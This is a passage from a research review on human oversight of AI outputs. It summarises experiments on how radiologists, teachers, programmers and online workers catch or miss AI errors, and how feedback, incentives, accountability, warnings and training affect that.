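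*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) also found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists made a separate error by treating the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent.

Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not. A shadow on the image raises her odds to three to one, and the AI's prediction alone would justify the same odds. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to nine to one, or 90%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and she should stay at three to one, or 75%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will be too confident when the AI agrees with her, including when both have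 misread the shadow.

A professional who is reluctant to follow an AI is therefore not necessarily good at catching its errors. The dermatology data that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed also suggested this.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Professionals might follow wrong advice from anyone, not just an AI. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses similarly whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared the two sources on a larger scale, with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers who had taught for about 20 years on average.

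Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's subject, together with a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, and a random half of the teachers read that an AI had given it, while the others read that a colleague had. The researchers also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A list stated which answers were correct. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers calculated

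fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient error | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted differences control for the teachers' subject, region and personal characteristics. For harsh errors, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30, which is 22% of 1.38. Without the adjustment, the increase was 0.20, or about 14%.

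This 22% is a difference in distance from the fair mark, not a 22% drop in how many teachers corrected the error. *AI blind spot*, an article from Monash Business School, part of one of the researchers' universities, blurs the distinction by describing a lower likelihood of correction. If every teacher had either left the harsh mark at 5 or raised it to 8, a gap of 1.38 would mean that 46% had left a colleague's mark unchanged, and the extra 0.30 for an AI's mark would raise that share by 10 percentage points.

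Most of the failure therefore had nothing to do with AI, since teachers stayed well short of the fair mark even when they believed a colleague had given the 5. Lack of subject knowledge can hardly explain this, because teachers had a list from which they could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Some teachers may have thought the student deserved a different mark for other reasons, but the results were much the same when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by one point.

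If the researchers had mixed harsh and lenient errors, the increase in one gap would have partly offset the decrease in the other, and the average effect of the AI label would have been only about 0.1. The separate results also raise the possibility that the label made teachers slightly stricter in both cases. Teachers who saw it gave slightly lower marks, which were further from the fair mark when the error was harsh and closer to it when the error was lenient. The same shift would therefore look like overreliance in one case and vigilance in the other. Whether this happened is unclear from the data, because the shift for lenient errors could easily be due to chance and its interval includes effects as large as the one for harsh errors, in either direction.

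Goulas and colleagues prefer another explanation, that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the AI's ability account for most of the effect on harsh errors. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though by a smaller margin when the error was harsh. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was better.

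Teaching experience made no reliable difference. The AI label increased the gap for harsh errors among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and had little effect on the others. The researchers advise caution about these differences because some of the margins of error overlap. The results don't suggest that teachers who are comfortable with technology are better at overruling the AI.

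### Code that passes its tests

The teachers had a list that exposed the error, whereas code reviewers usually have automatic tests that expose only some errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the tests find no errors. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, knew at least basic Python but were not necessarily professional programmers. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself.

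The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it passed the tests but had a silent defect that violated one stated requirement. In the remaining two, it visibly failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could question the agent, read the code and run it on their own examples before submitting it.

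One task was to add up what members of a club owed. The silent defect was ignoring refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the total wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). There is no comparable detection rate for the visible failures. Such a rate would be a poor measure of participants' ability to spot errors, because the tests exposed those failures and participants could not submit code until it passed.

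Skill in Python made a considerable difference. By their own rating of their level, participants fixed the following shares of silent defects:

| Python level | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The groups at either end are small, with beginners catching about two of 12 defects and advanced programmers about eight of 14. These are hit rates, so they don't show whether advanced programmers also changed more code that was already correct. By contrast, experience handing work to coding agents had no measurable relation to success in catching AI errors.

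Nearly everyone did some checking of their own, but most of it could not have revealed the defect or did not lead to a repair:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects without a targeted check of this kind. The largest share of missed defects came from participants who made only general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code. Choosing a useful check requires some idea of what could go wrong, and subject knowledge probably helps most with that choice. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on their screen but did not understand what it meant.

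Participants were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a manager could not have relied on them to ask for help. Participants spent longer on tasks in which they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but part of that time must have gone into repairing the code.

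Success rates varied even more between defects than between programmers. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a timetable task. In that task, the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes because one comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Any overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

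A visible failure may make reviewers more attentive, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because only six people were in the second situation.

### How far knowledge of the field helps

Across these experiments, more experienced people were usually better at catching errors that their knowledge allowed them to check. For example, they recognised a harmless widening in an artery or thought of testing a refund. Experience was not randomly assigned, so very experienced radiologists may also differ from beginners in confidence or in how readily they change their minds, which could affect the comparison. But in the mammography experiment they accepted correct suggestions about as often as beginners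 did, so reluctance to change their minds cannot alone explain their advantage.

Knowledge helps less when reviewers could find the right answer but don't act on it, as with the teachers who could have counted the correct answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which residents (doctors training in a specialty) classified breast images and recommended what to do next while seeing an AI's estimate of the patient's risk. When the estimate was wrong but the resident still classified the image correctly, the resident changed the recommendation to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. Residents paired a wrong classification with the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. Recording only the classifications would therefore have made the residents look safer than they were.

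Expertise also can't help reviewers catch errors when the AI gives them no output to check. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor might notice that many alerts were false, but the model gave no alert for the patients it missed, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time has no way to count them.

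Experts in these studies rarely worked outside their field. The radiologists read scans, the teachers marked exercises in their own subject and the programmers worked in a language they knew. A study by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, reported by Digital Health Insights, may show what happens when professional experience offers little guidance. Doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice. They seemed no better at spotting the AI's classification errors than laypeople in an earlier study by the same team.

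A more direct test would have mammogram and brain-scan specialists review both kinds of image, with the same number of planted AI errors in each. If each group did as badly as beginners on the other's images, experts' advantage in catching AI errors would come from cues learned in one specialty. If both groups kept part of that advantage, some of it would come from checking habits that carry over to other specialties.

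## Experiments on feedback, incentives and accountability

An employer who moves an analyst from emissions tables to drug trials cannot give her years of experience in the new field. But the employer can change what her pay depends on and what she has to do when she flags an output, and can tell her afterwards which of her decisions were wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested two of these changes, pay and the work of flagging, on 2,784 online workers in the United States who checked figures from emissions tables. (A journal published the final version in April 2026.)

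### Ten emissions tables

Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions such as those from business travel. A tutorial and a note on every screen explained which values counted. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made with such tables.

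They varied three things independently and assigned workers to the resulting eight groups at random:

- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Workers who marked a suggestion as incorrect either had to enter the right value or could move straight on.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, by being among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the other seven tables, where every group saw the same four wrong and three correct suggestions. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

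| Difference between workers | Wrong suggestions flagged | Correct suggestions flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three suggestions wrong, not right | No clear change | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No clear change |
| Correction required | Fewer | Fewer | 68%, against 66% without |
| Bonus on offer | No clear change | Slightly more, too few to matter | No clear change |
| More sceptical of AI | More | More | Higher |

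### The price of flagging an error

A worker with doubts about a figure could always move on by clicking "correct". When corrections were compulsory, a worker who clicked "incorrect" had to go back to the table, find the right value and type it in. This problem is well known in survey research, where respondents who notice that a "yes" brings follow-up questions start answering "no".

A reviewer has to check the figure whether or not she finds an error, but she does this extra work only if she flags one. She may therefore look carefully, suspect an error and accept the figure anyway. Flagging would probably take more work in an unfamiliar subject, where the right value takes longer to find, though the experiment did not test this.

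Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak, and workers also flagged fewer correct figures, which is a benefit. With four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, accuracy can rise by two points while the hit rate falls only if the false-alarm rate drops by about five points or more. Perhaps some workers looked for a replacement for a correct figure, found none and decided not to flag it.

Fewer flags of both kinds suggest a higher criterion for flagging. It is uncertain whether workers also became better at telling wrong figures from correct ones, because the difference in accuracy was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. A fund that is more concerned about missed errors than unnecessary rechecks would still be worse off. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging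 takes no more work than accepting.

### First impressions of the AI

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how workers treated the next seven. Beck and colleagues had expected an effect, and they cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues that found people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. They think that workers either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each suggestion afresh.

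Many workers may also never have formed the intended impression of the AI. Beck and colleagues do not mention giving feedback after each table, so only workers who noticed the early errors had a reason to become suspicious. If each error had a two-in-three chance of being noticed, only about 30% of workers would have noticed all three. The tutorial had shown everyone an example of a wrong suggestion, so even workers who then saw three correct ones knew that the AI could fail. Three tables give workers little experience with the AI, so the result is weak evidence of how reviewers behave after watching a system get hundreds of figures right.

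### Payment for accuracy

The bonus may have been too small. With one worker in ten winning £0.75, the average gain was 7.5 pence, and workers who doubted they could reach the top tenth had little financial reason to try harder. Results from earlier studies of online work are mixed on whether paying for performance helps.

A larger reward might not have helped either, because catching some of the errors required knowledge that workers lacked and could not have gained by rechecking the table. They caught 82% of errors such as a pair of swapped digits and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real value from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which values count. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from either the average emissions of the local grid or their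 own electricity contracts. Only 21% of workers accepted it.

The much larger bonus in Recchia and colleagues' experiment brought no clear gain in accuracy either.

Beck and colleagues believe their workers were already trying hard. Some workers wrote to say they cared about the task, and many spent longer on it than expected. Those who took more time caught more errors but also flagged more correct figures, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. So there is no sign that the bonus changed the criterion or sensitivity, and its effect on effort is hard to judge. The experiment did not measure workers' confidence, so we cannot tell whether any of the three changes affected calibration.

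### Attitudes that workers brought with them

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did, and mattered more for accuracy than anything the researchers varied. Among those who took the survey, the more sceptical half flagged more suggestions, caught more errors and were more accurate overall. More than half of the workers had not taken the survey, and they performed much like the respondents who were more favourable to AI.

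These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways too, such as what they knew about language models. Their advantage in accuracy also comes partly from the study's design. Sceptics raised more false alarms as well, and a reviewer who flags readily will often be right when most suggestions are wrong.

In an invented example, two reviewers have the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 0.9. The sceptic flags 70% of wrong outputs and 36% of correct ones, while the enthusiast flags 60% and 27%. When four in seven outputs are wrong, the sceptic judges 67% of all outputs correctly and the enthusiast 66%. When only 5% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 64% and the enthusiast's rises to 72%, although the sceptic still catches more errors. An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment might miss fewer errors but also pay for many needless rechecks.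 Beck and colleagues raise the opposite worry about AI researchers, who tend to like AI and may overlook its errors when they evaluate it.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that reviewers who are never told which outputs were wrong judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with them. Participants read about two people on a speed date and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a simulated model's prediction and gave a final answer.

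In the first experiment, 301 people started with 20 cases on which most people feel sure of their answer, according to a pilot study. One version of the model matched the majority view on 40% of these cases, another on 70% and a third on all of them. Each version was right 70% of the time, and participants never found out which predictions were right. They then judged ten cases on which people tend to feel unsure, where all three versions made identical predictions.

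Participants followed the model more if it had agreed with them more often earlier. Those at the highest level of agreement switched from their own answer to the model's more often than those at the lowest, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, as they would if they required stronger evidence before rejecting its predictions. They also believed it was more accurate. Participants relied on agreement even though each could win a dollar if their answer to a randomly chosen case was right.

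The method works for someone who is nearly always right when she feels sure. Let p be the share of such cases that she gets right and a the share that the AI gets right. If each case has two possible answers and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

| Reviewer right when she feels sure | Agreement with a poor AI (60% right) | Agreement with a good AI (90% right) |
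|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59% | 86% |
| 60% | 52% | 58% |
| 30% | 46% | 34% |

In her old field, the analyst is in the first row and can easily tell a good AI from a poor one. Suppose she now checks how many patients the main result of a drug trial covers. She is sure that the right number is the patients who finished the treatment, but most of the reports count everyone who was assigned to it. Where the two numbers differ, she is right only 30% of the time and agrees more often with the poor AI. If she then accepts the poor AI's answers whenever she is unsure, she is trusting the wrong system. The problem is even worse if an AI shares her misconception, because it will agree with her every time.

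Telling people how accurate the model had been largely solved this problem. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had got either 50% or 80% of them right. They followed the more accurate model more, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a reliable effect. Among people with the more accurate model, those who had often disagreed with it seemed to follow it slightly more than the others, possibly because they realised the mistakes had been their own, but the difference could be due to chance. Like agreement, the accuracy figure changed how much people followed the model both when it was right and when it was wrong. A reviewer can use a single accuracy figure to adjust how much she suspects the model in general, but not to identify which outputs to suspect.

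In a third experiment, participants became less willing to follow the model after disagreeing with it on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases on which they agreed. If they had mostly felt unsure about the cases on which they agreed, the disagreement made no difference. This suggests that a newcomer who is unsure about most outputs might spot an obvious mistake and still trust the AI. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

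### Feedback after every case

People relied on AI much more successfully in a 2022 experiment that gave feedback after every answer. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. An image classifier, simpler than today's AI systems, helped them with 192 of the photographs. Depending on the participant, the classifier was less accurate than people working alone, about as accurate, or more accurate. After each answer, the screen showed the correct category beside the AI's suggestion.

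People did better with any of the three versions than without help. Their accuracy came close to a theoretical maximum, which counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right. They must therefore have been good at telling when to overrule the AI.

But every participant received feedback, so the experiment cannot show that feedback was the reason. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also point out that people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and that having to state their confidence may have made participants think harder. The AI also displayed its confidence, as a darker or lighter shade of green. An analyst new to drug trials would lack that kind of expertise, and feedback might help her less because she would not understand why an answer was wrong.

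The experiment with blue and purple dots did isolate feedback, which mainly changed people's criterion, making them more reluctant to report rare targets. One possible remedy is to include more targets among the feedback cases. Epping and colleagues tried feedback with a balanced share of positive cases in a field experiment on medical labelling, but their participants labelled the images themselves rather than checking an AI's output.

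In some studies, "feedback" means a reminder to be careful, which can prompt more effort but does not teach people what an error looks like. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), Tatasciore and Loft had participants manage uncrewed vehicles in simulated missions and accept or reject automated advice. When their trust in the advice was inappropriate, some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not help participants use the advice more accurately, but a more transparent display did.

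None of these experiments gave people feedback in one field and then tested their judgement in another. Lu and Yin came closest by moving people from cases they felt sure about to cases they felt unsure about, but all the cases concerned speed dating. People expected the model to be as accurate on the second set as it had seemed on the first, and Lu and Yin warn that this can mislead them when a model performs differently on different kinds of data. An analyst who has learned that an AI copies 95% of emissions figures correctly may expect the same accuracy with drug trials, where nobody has measured it.

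### Having to justify a decision

A reviewer may also work differently if she expects to have to explain her decisions to someone else, even when no money depends on them. In the 1990s, psychologists tested how this accountability affected people using automated aids like those in aircraft cockpits. They studied two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite evidence against it.

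*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) presented accountability as a remedy after testing it with two groups of people. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

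*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a clearer benefit among students doing a simulated flight task. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors than students accountable for neither. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

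The pilots may have shown no benefit from added accountability because their profession already holds them responsible for every flight. If so, accountability should help most when reviewers don't already feel responsible for the AI's mistakes. The pilots' double-checking suggests that accountability works by making people put in more effort. It is harder to tell whether it also makes them reject more correct advice, because omission and commission errors are both failures to catch a fault and don't include false alarms. The automation in these studies was also much simpler than a language model, and its users could check it against instruments.

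The effect of accountability may depend largely on which decisions a reviewer has to justify. Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrules the AI. Like the rule that made Beck and colleagues' workers supply a correction when they flagged an error, this adds work to rejecting an output but not to accepting it. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations if each rejection required extra paperwork. Their results suggest so, but the workers only had to type in a number and did not have to defend it to anyone. Requiring reasons for accepting outputs as well would remove this incentive to let errors pass.

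### Consequences for other people

None of the experiments in this section varied the harm from a missed error, which often falls on someone other than the reviewer, such as a patient or an investor. That harm could influence reviewers differently from a bonus for accuracy. Such a bonus treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, but a doctor who overlooks a tumour does far more damage than one who orders an unnecessary second scan.

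According to signal detection theory, a reviewer should flag more outputs as missed errors become more harmful. Suppose four outputs in seven are wrong, as in the emissions experiment, and her d′ is 1. If missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful, the best threshold leads her to flag 78% of the wrong outputs and 42% of the correct ones. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold leads her to flag 99% of the wrong outputs but also 92% of the correct ones. She would then send back nearly everything, so the AI would save hardly any work.

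A more skilled reviewer, with a d′ of 2.5, can respond to the same stakes and still use the AI. Her best threshold catches 98% of the wrong outputs and flags 31% of the correct ones. An analyst whose sensitivity falls when she moves to drug trials can no longer do this.

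## Trials of warnings and training

Training might restore some of the skill that the analyst loses when she moves to drug trials. Her employer could teach her four things:

- that AI systems make mistakes
- where this particular system makes them
- how well she herself can judge a drug trial report
- how to find errors in such a report

Suppose a reviewer is checking an AI's work on drug trials. A warning that the AI can be wrong gives her a reason to check but no idea what to look for. If she knows that the system tends to swap treatment groups, she can check for that. If she judges her own ability accurately, she knows when to ask for help. She needs to know about drug trials to recognise a type of error that nobody has described to her.

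### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning stops people from following an AI's mistakes and from repeating them once the AI is gone. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common color determined the diagnosis. Participants first practised with feedback and had to get at least five of six pictures right.

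In phase 1, participants judged 60 pictures while a simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each. The suggestions were right for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colors (60% dark cells in the second and third experiments). In phase 2, participants learned that the AI was off and judged 25 more pictures alone. Five of these had the color mix that the AI had always got wrong, so errors on them could show that people had picked up its bias.

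The third experiment had 243 online participants in three groups. One group read that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations, then worked with the AI. Another worked with the AI after reading only that such systems can help to reduce human error. The last group read the warning but never had the AI's help. They made errors on the critical pictures at these rates:

| Group | Phase 1 (AI on) | Phase 2 (AI off) |
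|---|---|---|
| Warned, with AI | 32% | 15% |
| Unwarned, with AI | 35% | 24% |
| Unassisted | 4% | 6% |

Phase 2 used the same diagnostic rule without the suggestions. Most of the phase 1 errors must have come from following those suggestions, since the unassisted group made hardly any. In phase 2, errors fell by 17 percentage points among warned participants and 11 among unwarned ones, but both groups still made more errors than the unassisted group.

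In phase 1, errors were three points lower with the warning. The 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from nine points more errors to 15 points fewer, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In phase 2, the difference was nine points, with an interval from about zero to 18. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Vicente and Matute did not find this difference reliable either.

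They still conclude that the warning gave some protection, because in phase 2 the unwarned group made reliably more errors than the unassisted group and the warned group did not. But the warned group's error rate of 15% was nine points above the unassisted group's and nine points below the unwarned group's. If a gap of that size is too small to show that warned participants picked up the AI's bias, it is also too small to show that the warning protected them.

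The second experiment, with 198 participants and the same warning, gave a clearer result. With the AI on, warned participants made errors on about 17% of the critical pictures, compared with 30% for unwarned participants. After it was turned off, the rates were 14% and 28%. A rough average of the two experiments, weighted by precision, gives an estimated reduction in errors of about nine percentage points with the AI on (95% interval 1 to 16) and 12 points afterwards (5 to 18). The warning probably helps, but people who read it still follow many AI mistakes that they would not make alone.

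The warning may have had a limited effect because people noticed the AI's errors on their own. In the third experiment, 85% of warned and 81% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors. On average, those who had noticed any estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People still followed the AI despite knowing roughly how often it was wrong. Those who followed more of its mistakes also tended to rate it as more useful, so an employer could not judge such training by asking reviewers how useful they find the AI.

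The first experiment, with 175 students, varied the wording of the warning. In phase 1, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical pictures. Those who read that 80% were correct made errors on 20%, and those who read neither made errors on 29%. The difference between the first two groups was not reliable, though Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy. In phase 2, no two groups differed reliably.

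The warnings did not noticeably raise false alarms. In the third experiment, participants rejected about 1% of the AI's correct suggestions whether or not they had read the warning. But participants could compare the colors when in doubt. An analyst who cannot read a trial report cannot check the AI this way, so a warning might make her reject more of its suggestions, including correct ones. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

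Longer lessons about AI may also mainly help people who can check its output. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises a 2022 trial in which Chiang and Yin gave laypeople short lessons in machine learning. The lessons reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task and made no difference to the others. Their summary does not include the effect on false alarms. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, faulty suggestions still affected physicians who had taken a 20-hour course.

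### Practice with an AI that fails

Trainers can let people experience a system's failures instead of telling them that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches with 24 participants who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced cases in which the alarm failed to go off, while others were only told that failures might occur.

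Participants who had experienced missed alarms relied less blindly on the alarm and overlooked fewer problems when it stayed silent (omission errors). But they trusted its diagnoses no less and followed wrong ones just as often. They seem to have learned only about the type of failure they had experienced, much as people who practised finding one planted letter got little better at finding another. By analogy, an analyst who has seen an AI leave out figures may still accept a wrong figure from it. The trial was small, and its results don't show whether false alarms rose.

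*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that predates today's language models, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The result for wrong diagnoses fits this conclusion, but the drop in omission errors suggests that training can reduce part of the problem.

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave people practice in looking for an AI's mistakes. Their 234 online participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with help from a classifier that highlighted the words behind its answer. Participants did two rounds of ten reviews, and the classifier classified eight correctly in each round. Between the rounds, 177 participants did a debugging exercise with another eight reviews, half of which the classifier got wrong. They judged whether it was right, corrected its highlighting and then saw the answers. The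 other 57 classified eight reviews without feedback.

After the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and agreement with the classifier fell from 68% to 66%. Because each review has only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

- accuracy = 0.8 × (1 − F) + 0.2 × H
- agreement = 0.8 × (1 − F) + 0.2 × (1 − H)

According to these equations, participants caught about 48% of wrong answers before the exercise and 43% after it, while the share of correct answers they rejected rose from 28% to 32%.

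The exercise may not have caused the decline. Changes between the rounds did not differ reliably across conditions, including the group without the exercise, so participants may just have got tired. Still, there is no sign that the exercise helped.

One possible reason is that the exercise misrepresented the classifier, which was wrong about half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Participants already underestimated it after the first round, guessing on average that it had got about six of the ten reviews right when it had got eight. Seeing more of its mistakes was unlikely to correct that impression. In the group that saw the classifier's mistakes first, the share of initial errors that people corrected by following correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression caused the drop, although the order of the practice reviews made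 no reliable difference.

The exercise also gave participants no simple rule for predicting the classifier's mistakes. In 2021, Chiang and Yin had more success with a short lesson explaining that a model may perform worse on data unlike its training data. According to He and colleagues, the lesson reduced overreliance on the model in such cases. This kind of lesson could help an analyst who can tell when a document is unusual. But participants may also have rejected correct advice more often in unusual cases.

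### Judging one's own competence

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tried to help people judge their own ability in a trial with 249 online participants, who answered logic questions about short texts. For each question, they chose one of four options, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. There were two rounds of six questions, and the AI gave correct advice on four questions in each. After each round, participants estimated how many they had got right.

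Between the rounds, everyone answered four more questions. For half of the participants, these were a tutorial that showed the right answer and, after a mistake, explained why the chosen option was wrong. The others got no feedback.

Among tutorial participants who had misjudged their score in the first round, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial was highly effective at improving self-assessment. But they compared the same participants' first and second estimates, after leaving out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. People chosen for a bad first estimate tend to make a better second one even if they learn nothing, an effect known as regression to the mean.

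A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The tutorial had 124 participants, of whom 87 had misjudged their score and 37 had not. The average error of the whole group in the first round was therefore

87 × 1.67 ÷ 124 ≈ 1.17 questions

If people misjudged their scores only by chance, the 87 participants would have been off by about 1.17 questions in the second round even without the tutorial. They were off by 1.14. Some people probably do misjudge themselves consistently, in which case the tutorial caused part of the improvement. A comparison with similar people who had no tutorial would show how much.

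The same effect complicates another finding, that participants who had underestimated themselves did worse after the tutorial. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and the share of cases in which they accepted correct advice after an initial mistake fell from 68% to 45%. He and colleagues suggest that these participants learned they were better than they had thought and then overrated themselves, or lost faith in the AI after seeing it fail. But people who underestimate their score will often have had a lucky round, and this group's accuracy fell to about the average for all participants, 57%. Those who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51% and accepted correct advice more often.

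Liu's preprint on resilience reanalyses these data, comparing people who took the tutorial with those who did not. On questions where the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed accuracy by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9 to +6), so it had no detectable effect and a large benefit is unlikely. The original study by He and colleagues compared all participants in the second round and found no reliable effect on overall accuracy or on acceptance of correct advice, so there is no clear evidence that false alarms rose either.

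Better self-assessment does not necessarily help people find errors. A participant can correctly estimate that she got four of six questions right without knowing which four. If she realises that she is less accurate than the AI, she has good reason to follow it more often, including when it is wrong. Knowing her limits would be more useful if she could refer cases she was unsure about to an expert, but participants in this trial could only choose between their own answer and the AI's.

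A hiring study announced by the University of Washington in 2025 tried testing people for their own prejudices. The 528 participants chose three of five job applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When a simulated language model recommended only applicants of one race, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

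Bias was 13% lower when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious bias. The announcement does not include the calculation. If the 13% is a relative reduction and the AI's recommendations had, for example, raised the share of choices favouring one race from 50% to 90%, taking the test first would have lowered it to about 85%. Participants showed little bias when they chose alone, so the test may have worked by making them think about race while they read the recommendations.

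The study cannot show whether false alarms rose. The four applicants were equally qualified, so no single choice among them was wrong, and the AI's bias appeared only in the pattern of its recommendations. A reviewer who approves one shortlist at a time could easily miss such a pattern, even if they understood the job perfectly.

### Teaching people to find the errors

Vicente and Matute gave all participants practice that amounted to a short course in the subject. It was enough for people who then judged the pictures alone, but those who had the AI's help often did not use what they had learned when its suggestion was wrong. Subject training might therefore need to include practice in judging an AI's suggestions.

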